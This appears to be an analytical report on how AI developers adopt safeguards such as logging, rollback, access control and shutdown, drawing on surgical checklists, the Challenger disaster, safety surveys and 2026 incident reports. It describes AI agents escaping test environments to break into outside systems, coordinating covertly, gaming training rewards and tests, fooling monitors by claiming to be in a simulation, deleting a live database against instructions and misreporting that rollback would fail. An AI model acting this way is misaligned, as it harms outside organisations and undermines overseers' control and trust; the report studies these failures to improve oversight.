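Surveys like this one count a safeguard as present if someone says it is, and hospitals have found that such reports can conceal a lot. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity aloud and counting the sponges before the patient leaves. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced it in eight hospitals in eight countries and compared patients before and after. Deaths fell by nearly half. Ontario's health ministry later required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, measured the results at 101 of them.

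| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the "before" group | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations |
| Size of the "after" group | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| How hospitals introduced it | Local leader, training, feedback on weak points | Public reporting, no required team training |

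Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives there, but an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals is very unlikely.

Ontario hospitals reported at least 98% compliance with the surgical safety checklist after June 2010. Several years later, Facey, Baxter and colleagues observed 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in the province and saw how such a figure can arise (*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, 2024). Nurses often ticked every box before the surgeon had made the first cut. Teams rarely held the final debriefing, but the record showed that they had. The hospital wanted 100% of its charts complete, many nurses believed that "yes" was the only answer the form would accept, and nobody audited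 the reports.

In a Danish study, *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when they compared the records of 45 operations with video of the same operations. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but 47% according to the video. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently.

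Ontario's disappointing result may have causes other than falsely ticked checklists. Lucian Leape of Harvard, quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, thought that three months was too short to see an effect even if hospitals had fully adopted the checklist. Checklists may also achieve less where surgery is already fairly safe. A 2016 review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found a significant fall in deaths in four of the 18 studies that measured them, and none of the four was in a rich country. The original results may also overstate the checklist's benefit, since Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group and staff knew that researchers were studying them.

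The hospital evidence does show that people who fill in a form can report near-perfect use while skipping half the steps. An AI company that requires an engineer to approve each risky action by an agent could easily end up with a full set of approvals from engineers who read very little of what they approved. A safeguard is easier to verify when it leaves evidence that doesn't depend on someone ticking a box. For example, Grigorev's nightly job restores the latest backup and runs a query on it, so the query result shows whether the restored backup contains data.

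### Damage that engineers learned to accept

An organization can also follow its safety procedures faithfully and still accept a danger it would once have refused. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the engineers who designed the joints assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had partly eaten away one of the rings.

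They studied the damage, concluded that a ring could lose more material than this one had and still seal the joint, and noted that a second ring stood behind the first. They then classified the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, some of it worse, they analyzed it and again found reasons to accept it. The evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that cold weather would stiffen the rubber. They could not prove that the joint would fail, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

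Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In the near-miss experiments, individuals felt safer after a lucky escape, but NASA went further and based a technical standard on its escapes. The shuttle program had 24 safe launches before Challenger's last flight. This record was weaker support for the engineers than it seemed, because even if every launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of 24 safe launches in a row.

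Vaughan thought that pressure to launch contributed to the accident mainly by shaping what everyone regarded as normal engineering. A common view was instead that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan's claim is hard to test on one accident, and knowing in hindsight which warning mattered makes the earlier decisions look worse than they did at the time. Engineers accept minor damage in many machines that never fail, and a company that halted work after every anomaly would get little done.

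A team that runs AI agents could drift in the same way. Suppose an agent occasionally edits files outside its assigned folder without doing harm. The team investigates, records the behavior as a known quirk and turns off the alert. Requiring another signature might not prevent this, since NASA's engineers presented the damaged rings at formal reviews and senior managers signed off on them. Setting a limit in advance is not enough either. NASA's original design allowed no damage, and the engineers moved that limit a little after each flight. An automatic shutdown threshold has the same weakness if the team annoyed by the interruptions can also raise it.

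## What AI developers and deployers report having in place

Most of what outsiders know about AI developers' safeguards comes from the developers, who report them on forms, as Ontario's hospitals did with their use of checklists. The most detailed record is a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can do it safely, so it is not neutral. But it asks developers about specific safeguards and publishes their answers.

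### Answers from five developers

The July 2026 edition of the survey, part of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), had 34 mostly multiple-choice questions. Five of the nine companies in the index replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

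One question covered the safeguards a company requires when many of its own teams use a new model for normal work, and another covered what it has ready for an emergency. Companies could tick every item that applied, answer in their own words or skip the question.

| Safeguard | Z.ai | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days | Ticked | Gave no retention period | Blank | Blank |
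| Analyze all internal use for abnormal activity | Ticked | Described this for standard coding agents | Blank | Blank |
| Monitor live and automatically change suspicious outputs | Ticked | Described fast alerts | Blank | Blank |
| Limit staff access to versions of a model that don't refuse harmful requests | Not ticked | Did not mention it | Blank | Blank |
| Roll back a released model worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Ticked | Can roll back and did so in 2025; gave no time | Cited its policies | Blank |
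| Restrict a model's abilities worldwide, tested in the past year | Ticked | Can do this; mentioned no test | Cited its policies | Blank |
| Live emergency drill in the past year | Ticked | Did not mention it | Cited its policies | Blank |
| Written plan with a named commander and round-the-clock staff | Ticked | Formal plans, response leads, on-call staff | Cited its policies | Blank |

A blank answer is weak evidence that a safeguard is missing. The Institute told companies that it would publish their answers and that they could skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient. Google has run large websites for decades and can surely withdraw a faulty release, yet Google DeepMind left the rollback item blank. A company's lawyers may also prefer a general description to a ticked box, because a plaintiff could later hold the company to a specific claim.

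The companies' published policies address some of these gaps, but mostly with plans. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has promised an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to analyze them. Google DeepMind would add safeguards to internal use if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable without them. Meta has promised to regularly assess catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These promises don't show that any of the companies already keeps a full record.

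OpenAI gave the most informative answer in its own words. It described a monitoring system that covers all its standard internal coding agents. A powerful model reviews each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and tool use, and alerts staff to actions that may conflict with the user's intent or company rules. OpenAI also mentioned that in 2025 it rolled back an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. A real rollback is better evidence than a drill, but OpenAI did not report how long the rollback took or whether it covered internal use.

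Z.ai was the only company to tick all the emergency items, including a round-the-clock line to government agencies, which is not shown in the table. Yet the Institute's reviewers gave it a D− overall, against C+ for Anthropic, which ticked none of them. Z.ai has published no safety framework and commissioned no outside tests of its model before release. It reported a safety team of "10+" technical staff. If its answers are accurate, a small team can put these safeguards in place, and the largest developers could not easily claim that they cost too much. If its answers are generous, they show the same kind of discrepancy that the Danish researchers found between surgical records and video.

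Z.ai's rollback is also limited because the company releases its leading models for anyone to download. It can restore an earlier version on its own service within 12 hours, but it can't recall copies that other people already run. Even if its answer is true, a rollback may leave much of the model's use unaffected.

### Changes since 2025

The Future of Life Institute asked companies nearly the same questions twice in 2025. It published the results in *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) in July and *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) in December. Only three companies replied to the first survey, and five replied to the second. Cumming (2025) called the five replies a win for transparency in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, an announcement for the Institute.

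| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that replied | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |
| Ticked 30-day logging | xAI, Z.ai | Z.ai | Z.ai |
| Ticked tested rollback | xAI, Z.ai | Z.ai | Z.ai |
| Ticked tested restrictions on abilities | xAI, Z.ai | Z.ai | Z.ai |
| Ticked a live drill | None | Z.ai | Z.ai |
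| Ticked a written plan | Z.ai | Z.ai | Z.ai |

The share of respondents that ticked 30-day logging fell from two thirds to one fifth, partly because the companies that joined later mostly left the boxes empty. Only xAI changed its answer. It ticked logging in July 2025, appears to have ticked two other internal safeguards instead in December, and did not reply in 2026. It may have stopped keeping the logs, or a different employee may have read the question differently.

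xAI's first set of answers is useful for another reason. The company reported that it kept all internal inputs and outputs for 30 days while having no formal risk management for internal use and only four safety staff. Logging, on this evidence, doesn't require a large safety department. That fits the view that general-purpose safeguards take less planning than specialized ones, although it is one company's unverified answer.

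The clearest improvement is at Z.ai, which did not report a live drill in July 2025 but did in both later surveys. Its answers on analysis of all internal use and on live monitoring were less consistent. It ticked both in July 2025, neither in December and both again in 2026. A company could switch such systems off and on again within a year, but it is at least as likely that different people filled in the form. If so, a change of one or two ticks between surveys is very weak evidence that a company's safeguards have changed.

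OpenAI's answers about internal use went from describing when it would add safeguards to reporting one already in place. In 2025 it said that models with "Critical" abilities, the top level in its safety framework, would need additional safeguards during development, and that it had no such models. In 2026 it wrote that internal use becomes a meaningful source of risk at the lower "High" level of cybersecurity ability, and it described its monitoring of coding agents.

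The Institute also seems to have copied an answer into the wrong column of the 2026 edition's tables. OpenAI's column contains an answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and the same answer appears in Google DeepMind's column. With only five respondents, one misplaced answer can change a result by 20 percentage points.

### The case for logging all internal use

Internal use deserves a full record because it comes before release. The Future of Life Institute points out that a highly capable system usually has its first long interactions with the outside world while the developer's own staff are using it. New kinds of failure are therefore likely to appear then, before customers see the model. Outside safety tests may still be unfinished at that point. OpenAI answered in all three surveys that these tests ended after broad internal use had begun.

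A sample of the records would be a poor substitute for all of them. Suppose an agent does something harmful over three sessions, and the company keeps a random tenth of its sessions. The chance that it has kept none of the three is

0.9³ ≈ 73%

and the chance that it has kept all three is one in a thousand. Sampling works well for measuring how often a common error happens. It works badly for reconstructing a rare accident, which is when investigators most need the log.

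Storing text is cheap. If a developer's staff and agents exchange 500 billion characters a day with its models, 30 days of text would take up 15 terabytes at one byte per character. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte a month, storing it would cost $375 a month. A hundred times as much text would cost $37,500 a month, a very small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

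Reading the logs costs far more than storing them. OpenAI's monitor uses one of its strongest kinds of model at the highest reasoning setting, so checking each conversation takes a lot of extra computation. A company that pays for this probably also stores the conversations, though OpenAI gave no retention period. A smaller company could store all its logs and read only those it needed for an investigation. It would get no early warning but could still find out afterwards what had happened.

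Confidentiality is a better objection to complete logging than cost, since a developer's full log would contain unreleased research and personal data. Protecting outside evaluators' intellectual property can also be a good reason to keep no record. For this reason, Google DeepMind told the Institute, it does not log the inputs and outputs of evaluators who test its models before release. OpenAI offers evaluators the same protection on request where technically possible. Both arrangements may improve safety by making outside testing easier to obtain.

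These exceptions are narrow, however. A company can exclude outside evaluators from the log, encrypt the rest of it and require two people to approve any search. Privacy concerns are a reason to limit who reads the log and how long the company keeps it, but a much weaker reason to keep no log, since staff who do sensitive work with AI agents already leave traces in email, code and chat systems.

The Institute's form let companies answer that they were not yet logging but had a written plan to start once models reached a specified level of ability. No company appears to have chosen this option in any of the three surveys. Such a plan would be weak because the company would have to recognize when its models had reached that level, and it would have no earlier records of normal behavior for comparison. Waiting saves perhaps a few thousand dollars a month in storage, so delaying has little benefit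 unless the real concern is confidentiality.

Thirty days is a minimum and is too short for some purposes. PocketOS discovered its deleted database almost at once, but a subtle change to a model's training data could go unnoticed for months. Storing records for a year would cost about twelve times as much, or $4,500 a month in the example. It would also give a thief twelve times as much to steal, so a company might keep the full text for a month or two and a briefer record of agents' actions for longer.

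### An outside look at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had much better access than a questionnaire provides. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information on how they used and monitored AI.

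METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were able to, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would leave them an opportunity. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

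The conclusion suggests that a small incident was still plausible despite access control and monitoring, even at companies with some of the most experienced safety staff in the industry. This doesn't show that the companies underadopted safeguards, because a safeguard can be worth adopting and still leave some risk. METR estimated what agents might do and did not assess whether the benefits of further protection would outweigh its drawbacks.

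METR was frank about the terms it had accepted.

- A company could leave without any public notice at any time before it approved the release of its private information.
- Companies could remove or anonymize their private information. METR undertook to mention this only where it thought the omission highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- Companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the public report.

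The last of these terms improves on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval. The others probably make the published account somewhat more favorable to the companies than the private one. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and trying not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked the findings.

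Google and Meta left the Institute's survey questions on internal safeguards and emergencies blank, but both gave METR private information about their monitoring, so the blanks did not come from a general refusal to discuss the subject with outsiders. Z.ai, the only company that ticked nearly every box in the survey, was not among METR's four participants, so its answers have had no comparable check.

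### Companies that use agents

Outsiders know even less about deployers, and there are too many of them for an inspection like METR's to be practical. Surveys are more practical, but companies that sell tools for monitoring or restricting agents sponsor most of them. These sponsors benefit when a survey finds that many companies lack safeguards, and they can make that result more likely, without dishonesty, through the questions they choose. For example, few companies would claim "complete visibility" into their agents, but many more would say they keep a log.

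An October 2026 survey found that 70% of respondents let agents act without sign-off, while 49% could audit every action. These figures can carry little weight without the sample, the exact questions and the sponsor. Still, if the same companies answered both questions, simple arithmetic gives a lower limit on how many combine the two practices. Since 51% could not audit every action, at least

70% + 51% − 100% = 21%

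let agents act without approval and also lacked a full record of what they did. The true share could be as high as 51%.

That combination is more worrying than either figure alone. Dropping human approval for routine tasks may be sensible, particularly if the company can review and reverse the agent's actions later, but that is harder without a full record of them. The wording matters a great deal, though. "Let agents act" could mean letting an agent sort support tickets or letting it pay invoices, and a company with good logs of all its important systems might honestly answer that it doesn't record "every action".

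The British government's cyber security survey has no sponsor with something to sell, but its figures on backups and monitoring cover computer systems in general, so they show only whether a business has the foundations for controlling an AI agent. Since 88% of businesses had backups and 48% had monitoring, between 36% and 48% had both. At least 81% of large businesses had both.

Large deployers therefore probably start from a much better position than small ones, but neither figure shows whether their basic safeguards would work. PocketOS had backups, for example, but its agent was able to delete them. A monitoring system may also record an agent's actions under the name of the employee whose login it uses, so investigators can't tell the agent's actions from the employee's. Adding a few questions to an official survey could provide much more information, such as whether agents have their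 own accounts and whether they can access the backups.

### The safeguards companies report most and least

Rollback has the best reported coverage of the four safeguards. Z.ai reported having it in every survey, xAI reported it in one, and OpenAI has used it on a major product. Backups, which make rollback possible for deployers, are also far more common among British businesses than monitoring. Incentives could explain this pattern, because a company that loses its own data or ships a broken product suffers much of the harm itself. Habit could also explain it, since software companies restored old versions long before they had AI agents.

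The number of developers that report logging depends heavily on how logging is defined. Several describe some form of monitoring or promise to build more, but only Z.ai currently claims to keep complete logs of internal use for a stated period. Outsiders could most easily miss the absence of this cheap safeguard when a developer reports monitoring without saying whether it keeps a complete record.

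Access control is harder to judge because the Institute's only item on it concerned staff who want to use versions of a model that don't refuse harmful requests. xAI and Z.ai appear to have selected that item in December 2025, and no company selected it in 2026. The Institute didn't ask about agents' access, so the responses don't show whether an agent that writes code can also read customer records or delete a database.

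Shutdown is the least reported safeguard, partly because the Institute did not ask about it directly. Restricting a model's abilities worldwide is similar, but a company might be able to turn off web browsing for customers and still have no quick way to halt hundreds of internal agents. xAI's published framework includes a commitment to "fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. Stopping a system also requires someone with the authority to do it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It also recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the company's safety advisers.

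The survey data are not enough to turn these impressions into adoption rates. One of the nine developers ticked 30-day logging in 2026. If that answer is true, between one and nine of them keep such logs. If only one does, that would be striking evidence of neglect, since these companies could easily afford the storage. There would be no gap if all nine do.

More replies from companies would not remove the uncertainty, because a ticked box doesn't show how well a safeguard works. A better survey would ask for details that are hard to invent, such as the date of the last restore, how many minutes it took to stop every running agent in the last drill, and the share of internal tools that the log covers. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is stronger evidence than any ticked box because customers could notice the change. Customers can't see internal logs, so a developer could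 stop keeping them and still tick the box.

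## What AI incident reports show about missing safeguards

A serious accident can push a developer to publish some of the information in its internal logs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the accident that gave dates for what staff noticed before the break-in and what they decided to do.

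### Early warnings at OpenAI

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
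| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed, with a rebuilt service |
| July 19 | Another alert led staff to begin stopping the test |
| July 20 | Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

The agents had internet access again by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before.

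On June 27 OpenAI had a working alarm and people who responded to it. It could also act quickly, since on July 5 it took the affected service offline the same day. But it apparently had no rule telling on-call staff to stop a run when they were unsure what was happening.

The June decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked then. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so some suspicious activity is normal during the test. Suppose a developer gets 100 alerts about suspicious activity a year, and pausing for a day to investigate each one costs $50,000. Always pausing would cost $5 million a year, which would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least one $50 million accident every ten years. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many earlier alerts had been harmless.

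The restart on July 7 is harder to defend. By then staff knew that agents had taken control of a service and caused an outage. OpenAI had stopped the damage first, as Mace advises, but it resumed the tests before the right people understood what the agents had been doing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know of the agents' message board, or did not see why it mattered, although another team had seen the messages in May. More logging would not have fixed this, because the company already had the information.

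Rebuilding the service was a partial rollback that erased the agents' messages, but similar agents then went back to the same test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The main model involved had also been training during the weeks when messages and internet access were available. Restoring a server doesn't change what a model has learned, so a fuller rollback would also have restored an earlier version of the model.

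The full shutdown also took longer than the first stop suggests. A stop command is of limited use to a company without a complete list of what is running. Responders began halting ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert on July 19 and had blocked new ones by the next day. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of research models. On July 29 they found one more version and shut it down too.

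### Safeguards that products had and research lacked

OpenAI deliberately let many of its research jobs use the same credential to reach the internal software service, although common advice is to give each agent its own identity. It removed the shared credential from new research jobs on July 5 and 6, so at least this fix took little time once someone ordered it. But the agents regained internet access within days.

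A bigger gap was that the ExploitGym agents ran without the safeguards on agents' behavior that OpenAI provides with its products. Its commercial models come with filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work and standing instructions to stay within bounds. For its coding product, OpenAI also offers a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI later applied this reviewing model to records of the accident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

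OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it could roll back a released model and that it monitored all its standard internal coding agents. Its technical report says that monitoring had focused on coding agents rather than research jobs. Both accounts can be true, because the company protected its products and everyday tools more fully than its research. But the accident happened in research, which OpenAI's answers to the Institute barely covered, so a reader who relied on those answers would have had little warning.

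OpenAI had a good reason to turn off some safeguards. It wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, and a filter that blocks attacks would have made them look less capable than they were. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the same reason for testing without the usual filters.

The need to measure dangerous abilities explains only the absence of safeguards that change how a model performs the task, such as filters. It doesn't explain the missing monitors. Logs, and alarms that sound when an agent leaves the test area, don't lower a model's score. Sealing the network affects the score only if the model was getting outside help, in which case the original score was wrong. Anthropic has since resumed its cybersecurity tests with a monitor that ends a run when a model tries to escape.

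### Accidents that Anthropic found in old logs

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests, and stopped all those tests the same day. Among 141,006 runs it found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. The earliest dated from April. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

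The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic described in a September assessment. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity testing, and found no other case as serious.

In all four cases, the missing safeguard was access control. An outside company had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left an internet connection open. Either company could have checked the connection before the tests began, but neither did. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but this was false and did nothing to block the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the setup of the test environment.

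Anthropic already used stronger protection elsewhere. Since April, its security team had led a company-wide effort that included blocking outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters. Anthropic was also monitoring its internal coding agents. Anthropic says it overlooked tests in this work, especially those that other companies ran. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only run automated reviews of a sample of the records afterwards.

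The four incidents involved seven runs, with four in one incident and one in each of the others. If reviewers had checked a random tenth of the runs, they would have had a 48% chance of missing all seven and about a 1 in 2,900 chance of finding all four incidents. Anthropic could find the incidents later because it had kept the records it had not reviewed. If it had stored them for only thirty days, the minimum in the Future of Life Institute's survey, the January records would have been gone by the end of February, five months before anyone had a reason to look for them.

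These searches also provide a count of the runs where nothing went wrong, which most incident reports lack. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. An engineer who read 100 records every working day would need most of a year to find one, so staff could easily have concluded from experience that the tests were safe. But the rate describes Anthropic's mix of tests, and a single faulty test produced four of the six runs.

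Keeping a log doesn't guarantee that anyone will interpret it correctly. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old records, the monitors that block actions in real time caught the behavior reliably. But some of the monitors that review records afterwards would have missed the incident Anthropic found most worrying, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and these monitors treated that as true.

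### Two rollbacks that customers could see

In July 2025, the Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database even though he had told it to make no changes. As in Anthropic's tests, a prompt instruction was used in place of access control, and nothing enforced it. The missing protection was the separation of test systems from live ones, which software teams had long practiced. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would separate test and live databases automatically.

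The agent falsely claimed that rollback would not work, which suggests that a company should give users instructions for restoring their data that they can find without relying on the agent that caused the damage. Replit's repair did not protect customers of other platforms. Nine months later, an agent at PocketOS reached a live database from a test environment in much the same way.

Rollback worked on a much larger scale in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update it had released on April 25. Some testers had said the model felt slightly off, but other tests looked good and OpenAI went ahead. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began a full rollback the next day. OpenAI wrote that the rollback took about 24 hours.

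OpenAI's rollback of the flattering model took 24 hours. That is fast for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but twice the 12 hours specified in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The survey also asked whether companies had tested a rollback in the past year. OpenAI may have described its rollback in words because it met neither condition. By then, the model had been flattering customers for several days. OpenAI later said it would treat concerns about a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when other test results were good.

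### Who was harmed and how soon anyone noticed

OpenAI's agents also broke into Australian government websites in June 2026, including a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breaches in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address.

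| Incident | When it happened | Time until someone noticed | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | About two days | Customers |
| Replit deletion | July 2025 | Almost none | One customer |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | About seven months | Outside organizations |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | About three months for the earliest | Three outside organizations |
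| Australian websites | June 2026 | About two months | The Australian government |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | A week for OpenAI, less for Hugging Face | Hugging Face, users of other services and OpenAI |

Customers noticed the product failures within days, while the developers took between a week and seven months to find the failures in testing. However, the table can't include product failures that nobody has noticed.

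Much of this record fits the theory that firms skip protection when others would bear the loss. Most of the victims had no meaningful customer relationship with the developer and no say in how it ran its tests. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its own systems when it found the gap in a partner's systems.

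But OpenAI also put itself at risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents entered OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI then delayed the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. It also stopped training the main model involved and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. A company that understood the risk would have had strong selfish reasons to pause in June or July, which suggests that OpenAI also underestimated the probability of an accident.

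The rush to release models may have contributed too. Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn them about weak security, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that models could come out on time. OpenAI has said it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. If speed was the reason OpenAI didn't pause, the decision backfired, since a pause of a few days in early July would almost certainly have delayed it less than the accident did.

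Commercial pressure can't explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to release, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the Institute's tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so its case differs from Anthropic's, but it still shows that testers without commercial competitors can misjudge what a model will do.

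### What the companies added afterward

OpenAI made some changes within days and had only begun others when it published its report.

| Safeguard | In place or in use by late August 2026 | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and monitoring | Monitors that read models' reasoning during training and tests of leading models | Coverage of every job that connects a model to tools |
| Access control | No shared credential in new research jobs, stricter isolation for risky code | Further limits on outbound traffic |
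| Shutdown | Round-the-clock alerts, with authority for responders to end an experiment | Tools to halt all tests of a given kind across the company, and automatic stops if nobody answers |

The most important change may be that OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. On June 27, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause it unless they could show that the alarm was wrong. The rule is easy to write down, but the pauses will take time.

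The rule depends on what counts as a false alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use for longer. After a few dozen needless pauses, responders at OpenAI could start dismissing correct alerts too. Having outsiders check a sample of the dismissed alerts would help show whether this had happened.

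OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from this accident, so they should be better at detecting it than the next one. The June 27 alert did not prevent the break-in two weeks later, which is a reason to put more weight on the rule about pausing than on earlier detection.

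Anthropic asked outside testers of its less restricted models to check that the test area is sealed before each test, state what is out of bounds and monitor runs live. It also built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It announced these measures on August 31, less than six weeks after its search began, which suggests that it could have adopted them earlier. But that speed is not an entirely fair measure of what it could have done before, because Anthropic had paused its tests and was giving the problem far more attention than any single risk normally gets.

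Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, which is also evidence that companies can learn from one another's accidents. Households similarly bought flood insurance after seeing a flood on television. Much of that insurance later lapsed, so it would be worth checking in a few years whether the new monitors are still running and anyone is answering their alerts.

Some safeguards came before harm. In February 2026, months before these incidents came to light, Anthropic noticed signs that its Mythos Preview model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These choices were expensive, and nobody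 can say what they prevented. Anthropic described them publicly after its accidents, when it had reason to show it had been careful. Other companies may have made similar choices without disclosing them, so incident reports probably make developers look more neglectful than they are.

### What the companies' accounts leave out

Other omissions probably make developers look better. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit research group, to examine the Hugging Face break-in. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI limited their review to events between July 7 and July 13. That period began on the day the tests resumed, so it excluded the sighting in May, the alert of June 27 and the shutdown of July 5, which show the most about how the company handled warnings.

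OpenAI's own account of those events gives few reasons for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. This makes it hard to choose between the theories of underadoption. The on-call staff may have treated a small risk as zero, worried about a deadline, or judged sensibly that most alerts of this kind are harmless. A short explanation from the people who made the decision would be more useful here than more technical detail.

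Outsiders also can't assume companies report all their incidents. Earlier, OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a German programming wiki to trade tips on cheating in tests, and volunteer moderators had to delete the agents' pages. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

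People who know about an incident may have reasons not to talk about it. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Whoever is right, an employee who saw the firings might now hesitate to help an outside investigator.

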